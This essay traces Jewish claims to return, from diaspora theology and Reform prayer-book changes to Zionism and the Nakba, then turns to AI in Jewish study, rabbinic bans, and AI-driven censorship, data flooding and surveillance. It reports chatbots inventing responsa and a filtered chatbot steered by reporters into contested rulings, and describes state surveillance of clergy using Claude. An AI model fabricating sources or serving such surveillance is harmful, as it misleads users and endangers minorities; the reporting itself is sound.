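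Boyarin's friend Jeffrey Green, who moved to Israel in 1973, replied that this view does not match how Jews described themselves. Green points out in *Homeland Insecurity* that they called their condition exile, as Boyarin concedes, and knew where they lived and where their ancestors had lived. He adds that only a small elite ever studied the Talmud. Conversos who left Portugal and Spain thought of themselves as members of a Jewish "Nation" before they knew any Talmud, and had to hire rabbis from abroad. Boyarin also cites a rabbinic saying that God scattered the Jews so that no enemy could destroy them all at once, and treats it as a positive view of the diaspora, but a reviewer of his book in *Reading Religion* reads it as a sign of fear.

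Green is more convincing about how Jews understood their own lives. Most of them regarded exile as a misfortune and asked God to end it, even if they were comfortable in Baghdad or Kraków. But this reply does not refute the brothers' narrower claim of 1993. Most rabbis did expect God, not a political party, to end the exile. The brothers exaggerate when they claim that very few religious Jews were Zionists before the Second World War. Rabbis such as Zvi Hirsch Kalischer were calling for Jewish settlement in the 1860s, and religious Zionists had had their own party since 1902. Even so, most leading Orthodox rabbis of the time opposed Zionism or kept their distance from it.

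### Taking the return out of the prayer book

Emancipation made the claim to return politically awkward. In the early 1780s Johann David Michaelis, a German biblical scholar, argued that Jews who hoped to go back to Palestine would never be fully loyal citizens. The philosopher Moses Mendelssohn answered that the hope had no effect on how Jews behaved. In support he cited the oaths in the Song of Songs, which the rabbis read as forbidding Jews to take any step towards a return until God performed the promised miracles.

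Reform Jews went further and changed the prayers. The congregation of the Hamburg Temple, which opened in 1818, published a prayer book in 1819 that removed or softened many requests for the return. The city's rabbinical court forbade Jews to use it. In 1845 a conference of reforming rabbis in Frankfurt voted to drop the petitions for a return to the land and for a Jewish state. In 1885 fewer than twenty American rabbis met in Pittsburgh and adopted a platform. In its fifth paragraph, which appears in Posen Library's *The Pittsburgh Platform*, they wrote that they considered themselves "no longer a nation but a religious community" and therefore expected no return to Palestine and no restored sacrifices.

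The reformers' deletions suggest that both Jews and their neighbours understood the old prayers as a claim to a country, since there would have been little reason to remove words that nobody took seriously. Reform Judaism also showed that Jews could give up the claim and keep a synagogue, a Bible and a calendar. But in 1937 the movement's American rabbis called on Jews to help build a homeland in Palestine, and in 1997 they considered a platform that encouraged Jews to move to Israel. JTA contrasted that platform sharply with the one from 1885.

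### What Zionists took from the tradition

Many early Zionists did not pray at all. Theodor Herzl, the Viennese journalist who founded the political movement, knew little Hebrew. In *The Jewish State* (1896) he considered both Argentina and Palestine, and remarked that the very name of Palestine would attract people powerfully. Ordinary Jews in eastern Europe already knew where it was and why it mattered.

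Secular Zionists reversed the rabbis' priorities. They preferred the Bible, with its farmers and kings, to the Talmud, which they associated with exile. In 1937 David Ben-Gurion, later Israel's first prime minister, told a British commission that "the Bible is our mandate". Zionists made a hero of Bar Kokhba, whom rabbinic stories had treated as a fool or worse. They celebrated Hanukkah more for the Maccabees' military victory than for the miracle of the oil. They also turned the New Year for trees, a minor date for calculating tithes, into a day for planting trees. Some kibbutzim wrote their own Haggadahs, with passages about immigration and the harvest.

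Hebrew was the most useful inheritance. Hardly anyone had spoken it as a mother tongue for well over a thousand years, but generations of boys had learned to read it. Eliezer Ben-Yehuda, who settled in Jerusalem in 1881, campaigned for it as an everyday language, and teachers in the new farming villages did much to spread it. It gave immigrants from Poland, Yemen and Morocco a common language that none of them thought of as foreign.

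Some religious Jews saw this as theft. Joel Teitelbaum, the leader of the Satmar Hasidim, argued after the Holocaust that Zionists had broken the oaths and brought disaster on the Jews. In the Talmud, God threatens to leave the Jews' flesh as unprotected as that of gazelles if they break their oath. Religious Zionists replied that the nations had broken their own oath by oppressing the Jews so badly, or that the nations had agreed to the return, so the Jews were not taking the land by force.

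### Two documents and a disputed history

The nations' agreement came mainly from Britain. In November 1917, with its army advancing on Jerusalem, the British government promised in the Balfour Declaration to support a Jewish national home in Palestine. Ministers hoped to win Jewish support for the war in America and Russia and to secure the approaches to the Suez Canal. Some of them, including the prime minister, David Lloyd George, had also grown up reading the Bible. In 1922 the League of Nations approved Britain's Mandate to govern Palestine. The Mandate's preamble recognised "the historical connection of the Jewish people with Palestine" as grounds for "reconstituting" their national home there. It also protected the "civil and religious rights" of the other inhabitants, about nine-tenths of the population, but did not mention political rights for them as a people.

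The founders of Israel used the same history in the Declaration of Independence of 14 May 1948. They wrote that the Jewish people, after being "forcibly exiled from their land", had "never ceased to pray and hope for their return". They made this part of their case for a state, along with the Balfour Declaration, the Mandate, the Holocaust and the United Nations' vote of November 1947 to divide Palestine into a Jewish and an Arab state.

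Historians have questioned the phrase "forcibly exiled." Israel Yuval, of the Hebrew University, argued in *The Myth of the Jewish Exile from the Land of Israel* (2006) that Rome did not expel the Jews as a people in 70. In his account, the story of a general expulsion developed later, partly among Christians who saw it as punishment for the death of Jesus, and Jews adopted it. Few specialists now believe there was a mass expulsion, since many Jews already lived abroad and many others stayed in Galilee. But Rome did enslave many Jews, and Hadrian barred Jews from Jerusalem after 135, so the phrase is accurate for some Jews but misleading for the nation as a whole.

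Shlomo Sand, a historian at Tel Aviv University, went much further in *The Invention of the Jewish People* (2008 in Hebrew). He argued that most modern Jews descend from converts, including Berbers in North Africa and the Khazars, and that nineteenth-century historians created the idea of a single people going home. Toch places the theory of Khazar origins outside the mainstream. He traces most of medieval Europe's Jewish communities to the ancient Middle East, but he relies on continuities of ritual and literature because no direct evidence of the migrations survives. He finds only a handful of converts in early medieval Germany. Doron Behar and colleagues found in 2010 that most Jewish communities share some Middle Eastern ancestry, mixed to varying degrees with that of their neighbours. Israel Bartal, another Israeli historian, objected that Zionist historians had never hidden the conversions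 Sand claimed to reveal.

Sand is right that Jews are not a closed line of descent, but rabbinic law never required them to be. A convert is called "son" or "daughter of Abraham" and says the same prayers for return as other Jews. His argument therefore weakens a claim to return based on descent much more than one based on membership of a people. It also does little to explain why anyone migrated, since people act on what they believe about their ancestry.

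### The people already there

The strongest Palestinian objection does not depend on the facts of Jewish history. In 1899 Yusuf Diya al-Khalidi, a former mayor of Jerusalem, sent Herzl a letter through the chief rabbi of France. He acknowledged that Palestine was historically the Jews' country, but wrote that other people now lived there and would not accept being displaced. He therefore begged the Zionists to leave Palestine alone. Herzl replied that Jewish immigration would make the Arabs richer and that nobody wanted to remove them.

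Palestinian Arab leaders developed the objection under the Mandate. They argued that a people's memory of a country, however sincere, could not give it rights over those who had farmed and lived there for generations, and that neither Britain nor the League had asked the inhabitants for their consent. Rabbis had anticipated part of this charge in a midrash of the fourth or fifth century, which the Boyarins quote. It explains that the Torah opens with the creation of the world so that, if the nations call Israel robbers for taking the land, Israel can answer that God made the earth and gives it to whom he likes. This answer can persuade only people who already accept the Torah's authority.

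Zionists also had arguments that did not rely on scripture. They said Jews needed a refuge that no other country would guarantee. They also pointed out that international bodies had endorsed a Jewish national home, and that in 1947 Jewish leaders accepted partition while Palestinian leaders and the Arab states rejected it. Palestinians answered that they had not caused the Jews' need for a refuge, and that the partition plan gave more than half of the country to about a third of its people.

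In the war that followed, about 700,000 Palestinian Arabs, more than half of those in the country, fled or were expelled by Jewish and then Israeli forces. Historians still argue over how far the leadership planned the expulsions. Israel prevented nearly all the refugees from coming back and destroyed most of the roughly 400 villages they had left. In December 1948 the UN General Assembly resolved that refugees willing to live in peace with their neighbours should be allowed home. Palestinians call these events the *Nakba*, the catastrophe. Many families kept their house keys and taught their children the names of their villages, and they too maintain a claim to return.

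### Why it happened when it did

Jewish prayers had been much the same for a thousand years, so they cannot explain the timing of the migration. But Europe changed in the nineteenth century. Greeks, Italians and Germans won national states, and nationalists in many countries began to treat Jews as foreigners even where the law made them citizens. Jews could conclude that they needed a state too. From 1881, waves of anti-Jewish riots, known as pogroms, persuaded many Jews in the Russian empire that they had no future there.

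Some 2.4 million Jews emigrated from eastern Europe between 1881 and 1914. Only about 3 per cent went to Palestine, and many of these soon left again. The great majority, including people who had asked God every day to gather the exiles, chose the United States for its wages and safety.

Jewish migration shifted quickly when the choice of destinations narrowed. In 1924 the US Congress imposed strict quotas on immigrants from eastern Europe. Jewish arrivals in America fell from about 50,000 that year to about 10,000 in 1925, while arrivals in Palestine rose from about 14,000 to about 34,000. Economic trouble in Poland also pushed people out, but it does not explain why fewer went to America. By 1927 Palestine was in a slump, and more Jews left than came. After Hitler took power in 1933, arrivals there climbed to more than 60,000 in 1935.

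None of this could have happened on such a scale without British rule. The Ottoman government had tried to restrict Jewish settlement since 1882. Immigration still depended on the ruling power in 1939, when Britain limited it to 75,000 Jews over five years, just as Jews most needed a way out of Europe. The Holocaust then killed most of the people who might have come. It also won the Zionists sympathy abroad and left about a quarter of a million survivors in displaced persons camps, many with no home they could bear to return to. But the Holocaust cannot have been the origin of the state, because by 1939 the Jews of Palestine already numbered some 450,000 and had an elected leadership and an underground army.

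These causes explain why Jews needed somewhere to go, or how they could enter Palestine, but not why Zionists wanted Palestine, which was poor and already inhabited. In 1903 Britain offered the movement land in East Africa. Herzl, shaken by a recent pogrom in Kishinev, recommended it as a temporary refuge, and the Zionist Congress voted 295 to 178 only to send a commission to look at it. Most of the Russian delegates opposed even that, and some wept. The opponents included many secular Jews and men from Kishinev itself, while most of the religious party voted with Herzl because lives were at stake. Herzl closed the Congress by raising his right hand and reciting, in Hebrew, "If I forget you, Jerusalem". Two years later the movement turned the offer down.

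In Yemen the tradition played a larger part in prompting migration. In 1881 and 1882 Jews from Sanaa began to leave for Jerusalem, encouraged by rumours that land was available and by a verse of the Song of Songs whose letters seemed to give the year. Few of them had heard of European nationalism. The recently opened Suez Canal and renewed Ottoman rule in Yemen had made the journey easier. By 1914 a larger share of Yemen's Jews than of Russia's had moved to Palestine.

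Inherited memory therefore explains why Jews went to Palestine much better than it explains when they went or how many did. It is hard to see why any large group of Jews would have gone there if their prayers had not named Jerusalem. But Palestine would probably have attracted a few hundred thousand at most if America had stayed open to them.

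## How AI is entering the study of Jewish texts

Ever since scholars wrote the Talmud down, a Jew who wanted to know its position on a question has needed a copy he could read or a learned person to ask. The release of ChatGPT in late 2022 gave the public another option. ChatGPT uses a language model, an AI system trained on large amounts of text that answers questions, translates and writes. Jewish organisations now build study tools on such models, while some rabbis have forbidden their followers to talk to the models at all.

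### Sefaria's Library Assistant

Sefaria has put Jewish texts online for free since 2011. Its library has 383 million words and more than a million users a month, according to eJewishPhilanthropy's *As AI spreads, Jewish groups grapple with what it means for Torah study*. Sefaria launched an early chatbot in March 2026, and on 10 August it announced the Library Assistant, which anyone with a free account can use. The assistant finds sources on a subject, suggests related ones and makes rough translations of untranslated works. Its answers cite and link to texts in the library. Sefaria writes that the goal is not to "simulate rabbinic authority".

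Sefaria's AI assistant must not rule on Jewish law. According to Sefaria's *Getting Evals Right for a Jewish AI Chatbot*, if a user asks for a ruling, a correct answer supplies relevant sources and leaves the decision to the user. The assistant also may not play a Reform or Haredi (strictly Orthodox) rabbi, because Sefaria belongs to no denomination. The developers collected sensitive questions from online forums to test these limits. In one kind of test, the user claims that his rabbi, doctor and lawyer have all agreed to something dangerous.

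Other tools go further by offering guidance or rulings. Aish, a Jewish educational organisation, runs an "AI rabbi" modelled on one of its own rabbis, with a notice telling users to consult a human rabbi before acting. A service called Rebbe.io gives instant rulings with sources. A writer in J. Weekly describes how it settled a group-chat argument about walking past motion-sensor lights on the Sabbath. Michael Kellman, Sefaria's chief product officer, told eJewishPhilanthropy that seeing a "Maimonides bot" answer questions about stem cells made him want to run in the other direction.

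### Answering from memory and answering from a library

A language model learns by predicting the next word in a vast amount of text and adjusting itself when it is wrong. If someone asks whether Jews may eat rice on Passover, the model builds an answer piece by piece from what usually follows such a question, rather than looking it up in the books it learned from. The answer will probably be right, because many writers have discussed Karo's and Isserles' views on rice. But if someone asks for a responsum on an obscure subject, the model may produce a believable author, title and number for a responsum that nobody wrote.

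SJSU Library's *How It Works* describes the usual way a model answers from retrieved texts. A program searches a collection, adds the results to the user's question and sends both to the model, which then writes an answer with references. The model still composes the sentences, but it can draw on the retrieved passages.

Sefaria's version has a few more steps, which Sefaria's *Learn about the technology and guardrails of our library chatbot* sets out:

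1. A program sorts the question into detailed study, general discovery or translation.
2. The assistant searches the library for particular words, and also for passages with a similar meaning that use different words.
3. It follows existing links between texts, for example from a verse to its commentaries.
4. Claude, a language model made by the company Anthropic, writes an answer with links to the passages.

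A reader can therefore open the source and check the answer. Sefaria also runs a script to test whether each link leads to a real page, but the script cannot check whether the page supports the claim. The search may also miss the passage that matters most. Staff review answers for these problems and can change the assistant's instructions at any time without writing new code.

*IslamicLegalBench* (Elmahjub, Qadir and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of an earlier test of American legal research tools, in which retrieval reduced errors but left many. One tool that searched a legal database gave accurate answers 65 per cent of the time and false or unsupported ones 17 per cent of the time. For another such tool, the figures were 42 and 33 per cent. GPT-4, without searching a database, scored 49 and 43 per cent. These systems are now well out of date.

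The newest models invent far fewer citations, even without a search. *NitiBench+* (2026) tested 33 models on Thai law and checked every section they cited from memory against the statute book. Claude Fable 5.2 invented one citation out of 4,940 and Gemini 4 Argon one out of 3,692. Some weaker models invented thousands. Jewish law is probably harder, because it has no single statute book and its responsa are spread over many volumes, some little known.

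### A translation and a map of citations

In February 2026 Sefaria published the first complete English translation of the *Kli Yakar*, an early seventeenth-century commentary on the Torah by Shlomo Ephraim of Luntschitz. Claude 3.7, an older AI model, produced the draft. Francis Nataf, a rabbi and translator on Sefaria's staff, spent six months comparing every word with the Hebrew. According to eJewishPhilanthropy, one person working without the AI draft would have needed about eighteen months.

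Nataf told Sefaria (2026) that the draft was about 98 per cent accurate. If he meant 98 per cent of the words, a 300-word page would contain about six mistakes, so the draft was useful but needed editing before publication. The model missed wordplay and some complicated uses of *gematria*, interpretation based on the numerical value of letters. It also changed style from one paragraph to the next.

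Nataf chose the *Kli Yakar* partly because it was easy. It tends to stay with one idea, and most of what it discusses is in the Torah, which the model handled well. An experiment with the *Mishnah Berurah*, a commentary on part of Karo's *Shulhan Arukh*, went badly because that commentary refers so often to other works. The model also handled Aramaic poorly. The tools Nataf tried were weakest on legal writing, though later models may do better.

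Jewish law requires a human scribe for a Torah scroll, but Nataf points out that it does not require a human translator. Sefaria puts an outlined star on AI-assisted text that a person has reviewed and a solid star on AI text that no one has reviewed. An Italian project is using similar methods on the Babylonian Talmud. Papini, Albanesi and colleagues found that combining language models with a store of existing translations could improve the drafts a human translator starts from (*Experiments on the Use of LLMs for the Translation of the Babylonian Talmud*, 2025).

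Brown University's *Large-scale AI analysis to explore how centuries of knowledge passed through Jewish communities* (2026) describes a three-year project led by Michael Satlow, with three researchers in Israel and a grant of $249,956. The team plans to use AI to analyse more than 130,000 texts written between 200 and 2000 CE and map who cites whom. Satlow wants to find out which rabbis other writers cited most, and which people carried ideas from one region to another.

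The project could test much of what historians have inferred from scattered letters, such as how quickly Babylonian rulings spread to Spain. But a map of citations shows only the people authors thought worth naming. Ibn 'Awkal, the Fustat merchant who had the geonim's answers copied and sent them on, might hardly appear on it, and neither would the women who taught their daughters the food laws.

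### How well do the models know religious law?

Nobody seems to have published a large, systematic test of language models on the Talmud or Jewish law, at least in English. Sefaria explains how it tests its assistant but does not give the scores.

In one of a few informal trials, *LLM Semicha, Part I*, a blog post apparently written in early 2025, tested three models on part of one question from an ordination exam of Israel's Chief Rabbinate. The question was about why a forbidden food that will later become permitted stays forbidden when mixed with permitted food. Claude Sonnet 3.5 got three marks out of ten. ChatGPT and DeepSeek got none, even though both could search the internet. DeepSeek also cited a medieval gloss that does not exist. This is very little evidence about current models, since one person marked one partial answer from each of three old ones.

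A rabbi's trial from August 2026 is more recent but even smaller. Mann (2026) asked three models which blessings to say over seven foods. All three models were right about the foods with one correct answer. On foods where rabbis disagree, the models' answers differed, and some were more accurate than others.

The nearest thing to a proper test is *IslamicLegalBench*, from February 2026. Like Jewish law, Islamic law grew through commentary and individual rulings, and its schools often disagree. An expert in Islamic law drew questions from 38 legal works covering seven schools and 1,200 years. Elmahjub and colleagues put 718 questions to nine models, which had to answer without searching, and used another model to mark the answers. The best model was right 67.65 per cent of the time and gave invented or unfounded information 21.25 per cent of the time. Several were right less than 35 per cent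 of the time.

The models did worst when a question required exact wording, such as listing the conditions of a contract. They did better at explaining the reason behind a rule, where general knowledge could help more. Six of the nine models accepted false assumptions in questions more than 40 per cent of the time. One such question falsely stated that a marriage needs four male witnesses and asked what happens if only three attend.

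A Jewish version of the test might produce better scores, because AI developers already train on Sefaria's library. Elmahjub and colleagues looked for works that are hard to find online, so that models could not have memorised them. The form of the questions also matters. *IslamicMMLU* (Abdelaal, Al Haffar and colleagues, 2026) gave 26 models more than 10,000 multiple-choice questions on the Quran, the traditions about Muhammad and Islamic law. The best model averaged 93.8 per cent and the worst 39.8. Choosing the right answer from a list is easier than producing it, as a model must do when someone brings it a real problem.

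Knowing a religion's rules is also different from giving advice that respects them. Kadous, Olsen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *FaithfulBench* with 555 moral dilemmas from eight traditions, 48 of them Jewish. They based these mainly on *Mesillat Yesharim*, an eighteenth-century guide to character by Moshe Chaim Luzzatto. They decided against a law code because no code can be relied on for a verdict without its commentaries and responsa.

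In each conversation, the user asked for advice and then pushed for the answer he wanted. Two AI judges scored the advice from −1, if it went against the user's tradition, to +1, if a wise member of that tradition would endorse it. For the Jewish dilemmas, Kadous and colleagues tested every model under three conditions: with no information about the user's religion, with one line saying that he was a practising Jew, and with a page of guidance on Jewish counsel.

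| Model (Jewish dilemmas) | Religion not stated | Religion stated | With guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +0.51 | +0.80 | +0.98 |
| Inkling | +0.43 | +0.78 | +0.97 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | +0.33 | +0.67 | +0.93 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | +0.11 | +0.45 | +0.98 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.53 | −0.44 | +0.01 |
| Average | +0.17 | +0.45 | +0.77 |

The last column probably overstates the models' ability, because the judges had the same page of guidance. Still, the rise from the first column to the second suggests that most of the models could give advice a practising Jew would recognise, but often didn't unless they knew whom they were advising. Kadous and colleagues read failed conversations from all the traditions and noticed that models tended to treat obligations as options. One model correctly told a Muslim office worker that Friday prayers were a distinct communal duty, then told him that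 only he could decide whether to skip them for a meeting.

### The bans

Haredi rabbis had been through a similar fight over the internet. In 2012 some 40,000 Haredi men filled a New York baseball stadium to hear rabbis denounce it. In *These rabbis are making a case against AI. Will anyone listen?*, the anthropologist Ayala Fader told Keene that the original aim was a total ban. The rabbis soon saw that this was impossible and settled for filters, and many Haredim now use "kosher" phones with no browser.

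AI chat services that work by text message got around this compromise. In 2023 rabbis of the Skver Hasidim, in New York State, forbade their followers to use AI in any form, even by telephone. On 4 January 2026 Elya Ber Wachtfogel, head of a yeshiva (an academy for studying Talmud), gathered more than a dozen senior rabbis, including elders of four Hasidic dynasties, in Lakewood, New Jersey. They agreed to hold a communal fast, and then to work for a ban on AI texting or for phones that block it.

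The rabbis had not announced a date for the fast when Keene wrote about the meeting. In October, Byron still described the fast only as planned (*The Jewish Case Against AI*, 2026), so it may never have taken place. The meeting's decisions bound only the rabbis' followers, and other Haredi groups mocked them.

Besides objecting to forbidden content, the rabbis at Lakewood worried that people who get used to a chatbot telling them what they want to hear will find real marriages and friendships harder. They also thought that teaching about the Torah must come from a Jew, who has a soul. Above all, they regard study as toil, an idea they trace to Rashi. One leader told Keene, "It's not just end result. It's the process." He wanted people to open the book and find a question and an answer themselves, and did not want a ready-made talk for his Sabbath table.

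A more accurate model would not resolve this objection and might strengthen it. But earlier generations also found ways to shorten the work. Some Polish rabbis objected that the *Shulhan Arukh* let judges avoid the Talmud, but they lost that argument. Modern students have translations and searchable databases. Defenders of AI can reasonably say that it removes one more obstacle for people who would otherwise not study at all. Critics can answer that people still have to read a code or a translation, while a chatbot can write the whole talk for them.

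In February 2026 the rabbis of Gur, one of Israel's largest Hasidic groups, banned any "dialogue" with AI, even for work. According to Israel National News, they wrote in a letter that AI was more dangerous than the completely open internet, and they also forbade automated customer service that uses it. Members may use some tools that only produce an output, such as a picture, under the supervision of a Gur office. The rabbis explained that many people had found a convenient "friend" in a "non-living entity" and become addicted to talking to it.

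In an emergency broadcast in May, the Satmar rebbe, who leads another large Hasidic group, warned that even a kosher phone could now connect its owner to impurity in a moment. He said that boys, girls and married students had already fallen victim, and he asked his followers to avoid phones with preinstalled AI apps.

### Can a machine give a ruling?

Many rabbis outside these groups use AI but deny it any authority. Aharon Harel, head of the Moriah Yeshiva in Israel, said in a lesson reported by Amar (2026), in *ChatGPT and the Shulchan Aruch*, that he tries something with it almost every day "because it gets half the things right." It had also referred him to responsa that do not exist, with convincing titles and references, and had made something up in response to almost every complicated legal question he tried. His experience is hard to compare with the Thai results because Amar does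 not name the models Harel used.

Harel finds AI useful for locating sources, as long as someone checks them in the books. When he could find nothing explicit in the *Shulhan Arukh* on one question, AI suggested a starting point. He then studied earlier and later authorities himself and consulted another rabbi. He will not let AI choose between authorities who disagree or apply the law to a difficult case.

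Harel's main reason would still hold however accurate AI became. He thinks a rabbi who rules on the law needs a tradition received from teachers, good judgment about people's circumstances, humility and reverence for God. He is afraid of misleading the person who asks him, and he considers that fear part of the work. In his view, AI cannot be humble, even though it can apologise for a mistake.

Mann reaches a similar conclusion from the story of the oven. In his answer, also on Yeshiva.co, he writes that the Torah gives decisions on new and difficult questions to human scholars, whose process outweighs even a sign from heaven. He thinks people could trust a future machine with settled facts, as they already trust a knowledgeable friend. He compares today's AI to a brilliant study partner who is new to the Torah, and thinks it is usually irresponsible for people to use it for information if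 they cannot check the answers.

The Talmud's rabbis took much the same view of the reciters. They needed the reciters' memories but distrusted their rulings. The comparison supports Harel and Mann on who may rule, but it also shows that this kind of authority depends on people asking a rabbi. Someone who asks a chatbot may never ask anyone else, whereas a reciter had a rabbi nearby to correct him.

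Binyamin Chuta, a Haredi authority on Jewish law in Israel, told Spiriton (2026) in *The Haredim's New, Liberal Friend* that AI talks a lot of nonsense now but will improve. The improved version worries him too, because he expects that it will show people every opinion and they will follow the easiest. Chuta says he would never list opposing views for a questioner and let him do as he liked.

Sefaria presents several views because Jewish texts preserve disagreement, as the Mishnah does from its first paragraph. The tradition also supports giving a single answer. Scholars recorded the losing opinions, but a person unsure whether a pot was kosher usually took it to one rabbi and accepted his answer. Sefaria's assistant gives ordinary users the kind of choice that used to belong mainly to scholars.

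### The filtered computers in Bnei Brak

Spiriton's article, published in April 2026 by the Israeli news organisation Shomrim, describes how reporters tested internet filters. The reporters used a public computer centre in Bnei Brak, a largely Haredi city near Tel Aviv. Its computers had the strictest level of filtering, which had once allowed little more than email and government websites. Posing as a yeshiva student, they asked a chatbot about subjects on which the community has firm teachings.

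When the "student" said that he was attracted to men, the model told him that many people go through similar experiences, warned him about conversion therapy and explained how to reach support groups. A conversation about God moved on to theologies that deny God exists. The model also encouraged him to join the army, which most Haredi rabbis oppose for yeshiva students. It quoted the rabbinic rule that in a commanded war even a bridegroom leaves his chamber, and treated it as decisive. Rabbis disagree about how the rule applies to full-time students today, so the model had effectively ruled on a disputed question.

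The reporters were trying to get these answers, so their test shows that the filter could fail, but not how often it fails for ordinary users. Their interviews suggest that AI use is common anyway. Two of Chuta's daughters use AI in their jobs in graphic design and accounting. David, a 32-year-old from a very conservative community, said that almost everyone there has internet access and consults ChatGPT. Some of his friends had removed the stricter filters because they made AI useless for their jobs.

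Malki, who is 21, left an insular Hasidic community about a year before the article appeared. She had grown up believing that the outside world was monstrous, as were the organisations that help people leave, so she did not dare contact them. While her parents were trying to marry her off quickly, she began asking AI about everyday matters, and later about how large families affect people, how to find work and how to tell her parents she was leaving. She told Spiriton that she could not imagine having gone through it without AI.

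She was already thinking of leaving and had internet access before, so AI may have made it easier for her to leave rather than caused her to. Chuta says outside views do more damage in Haredi society than elsewhere because everything there follows the Torah's perspective. Malki remembers a world with only one answer and says AI gave her "an unrestricted platform on which to think".

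## What control of information through AI could and could not reach

Malki found her AI adviser unrestricted, but the company that ran it could have changed its answers overnight, and a government could have ordered the company to do so. No study has tested how well an identity carried by texts, rites and teachers would withstand such control, so any answer has to be inferred from how AI systems already treat other subjects and other minorities, and from how Jews fared under earlier rulers.

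Control of information through AI involves four powers: filtering what people can read, altering texts or flooding the web with new ones, shaping the answers and lessons people get, and watching what they do. A ruler may have one without the others, and each threatens different carriers of identity.

### Filtering

The best evidence on filtering comes from China. *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, reports that AI now does much of the online censorship there. Software scans posts, flags possible violations and deletes banned material within seconds. Where deletion would be awkward, it can push a post down the search results or show it to fewer people.

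Companies still employ human censors to catch new slang and coded references and to correct the software's mistakes. Ryan and colleagues looked at more than 100 job advertisements and found that the usual pay for an entry-level reviewer was about $420 to $840 a month. They expect companies to need fewer human censors in the future.

Chinese rules also apply to the models themselves. Under a national standard, developers should reject any source of training data if more than 5 per cent of its content is "illegal or undesirable". *R1dacted* (2025) tested DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in late 2024, on 10,030 prompts that tended to trigger censorship in its sister model R1. V3 censored about 13 per cent of them. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) found that two Chinese models refused more questions about Chinese political figures than about others. It also warns that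 some apparent refusals occurred only because a model did not recognise the name.

A filter on AI output could not remove the Bibles people own or the prayers they know by heart. It would probably do the most harm to people who have not yet learned anything about Judaism, such as a teenager with secular parents who wants to know what the Sabbath is. Families who already practise would notice little for a generation, but their books would wear out, and their grandchildren would depend on whatever the filter let through.

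### Altering and flooding

A ruler who can't remove a text may be able to drown it out with other text. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows that this already happens in politics, probably without anyone planning it. Models learn largely from text on the web, where state media is free and plentiful. In one open collection of Chinese training text, 3.1 million documents, or 1.64 per cent, shared long passages with articles the Chinese state had scripted or selected. Among documents that mentioned particular leaders and institutions, the share was between 3 and 24 per cent. Only 12 per cent of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so the wording had spread well beyond them.

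Waight and colleagues then trained a small model further on scripted articles. After 6,400 articles, almost 80 per cent of its answers in Chinese were more favourable to China's government than the original model's. The original model described China as an autocracy, while the version trained on 64,000 articles called it a democracy.

They also compared commercial models' answers in English with answers in the main languages of 37 countries, including Israel. Where the press was less free, the answers in the local language tended to be more favourable to the government. This is only a correlation, but the training experiment gives it a plausible cause.

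Waight and colleagues name religious denominations among the institutions that could influence models in the same way. They expect the effect to be strongest when an institution publishes a great deal, repeats its key ideas in the same words, and uses a language that is little used online and mostly confined to one country. Much of rabbinic literature fits this description, which probably protects its wording. Training data contains a vast number of identical copies of the opening of the Shema, and a forger would have to produce even more copies of an altered version.

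Newer writing in a small language would be easier to swamp with other text. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, found that state media made up 17.8 per cent of the Uyghur pages in a large web collection used for AI training. That figure includes every government's outlets, not only China's. Yiddish and Ladino may be similarly exposed, since one determined publisher could supply much of the online text in either language.

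Developers can defend their models by filtering training data. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) cites an audit in which ten leading chatbots repeated a Russian network's false stories in about a third of their responses. TildeOpen's developers therefore screened their Russian-language data especially carefully, topic by topic. This was reasonable, but it also let a few engineers decide which Russian views their model would learn from.

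### Shaping answers

Changing a model's instructions is much quicker than changing its training, and a single edit can reach every user at once. According to Waight and colleagues, xAI acknowledged that a change to the software behind its chatbot Grok had steered it towards a particular political topic.

Religious advice also seems easy to steer. In the tests by Kadous and colleagues, a page of guidance greatly improved the models' scores on Jewish dilemmas. Nobody seems to have tested a page written to weaken a user's observance. A well-trained model might refuse to follow such a page, but that is not a safe assumption.

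AI can change people's minds as well. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *Science* in December 2025 on experiments in which nearly 77,000 people in Britain discussed political issues with 19 models. The conversations shifted opinions, and the methods that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. A single chat about policy is weak evidence of how AI could affect an identity that a family acts out every week, but an AI tutor would have a child's attention for years.

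Control of information through AI is the most dangerous of these powers for rabbinic Judaism, because it depends so heavily on teachers and interpreters. Someone who used to ask a rabbi whether a pot was kosher may now ask an AI assistant, and whoever controls the assistant has then taken the rabbi's place without having to argue with him. Rabbis are spread over many countries and answer to no single authority, which made them hard to control, but the AI tools that might replace them mostly run on models from a few companies.

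### Watching

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an intelligence desk for religious affairs, apparently in China, that used the company's Claude models. The desk compiled files on Catholic cardinals across Asia, the Presbyterian Church in Taiwan, Tibetan Buddhists and followers of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans. The files listed birth dates, social media accounts, scandals and anything that might give officials leverage over a person. It also collected floor plans of religious buildings. Anthropic thinks one operator was doing the work of a team of analysts.

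Accounts linked to Iranian state propaganda bodies used Claude to produce material against the Bahá'ís, a persecuted minority. None of these cases concerned Jews, but an office that can keep files on cardinals could also keep files on rabbis. In *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (Axios, 2026), Anthropic's head of threat intelligence said that AI was making surveillance cheaper without fundamentally changing whom governments target. Cheaper surveillance is still a threat to minorities that governments already target.

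Jewish practice is easy to watch because so much of it happens at known times and places. *How much privacy should you expect at church?* (Pidcock, 2026) describes a church in Rockwall, Texas, where AI cameras can follow staff, members and visitors around the building. The church installed them itself, but a state could point similar cameras at the door of a synagogue.

An interview about China in Global Issues' *The State Is Using Generative AI to Engineer Reality Through Informational Gaslighting* (2026) recommends that people protect themselves by leaving few digital traces and discussing sensitive matters face to face. It adds that these precautions offer little protection in Xinjiang, where surveillance is everywhere.

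### Which carriers are exposed

Nobody has measured how well these powers would work on the texts, laws and rituals that carry Jewish identity, so the ratings in this table are judgements based on the history and the evidence about AI.

| Carrier | Filtering | Altering or flooding | Shaping answers and lessons | Watching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scrolls and printed books | Weak while old copies last | Weak, since readers can compare copies | Strong on people who never open them | Moderate, through records of sales and loans |
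| Memorised prayer | Weak | Weak among adults | Moderate, through children | Weak if a person prays alone |
| Household customs | Weak | Weak | Moderate | Strong in a home full of connected devices |
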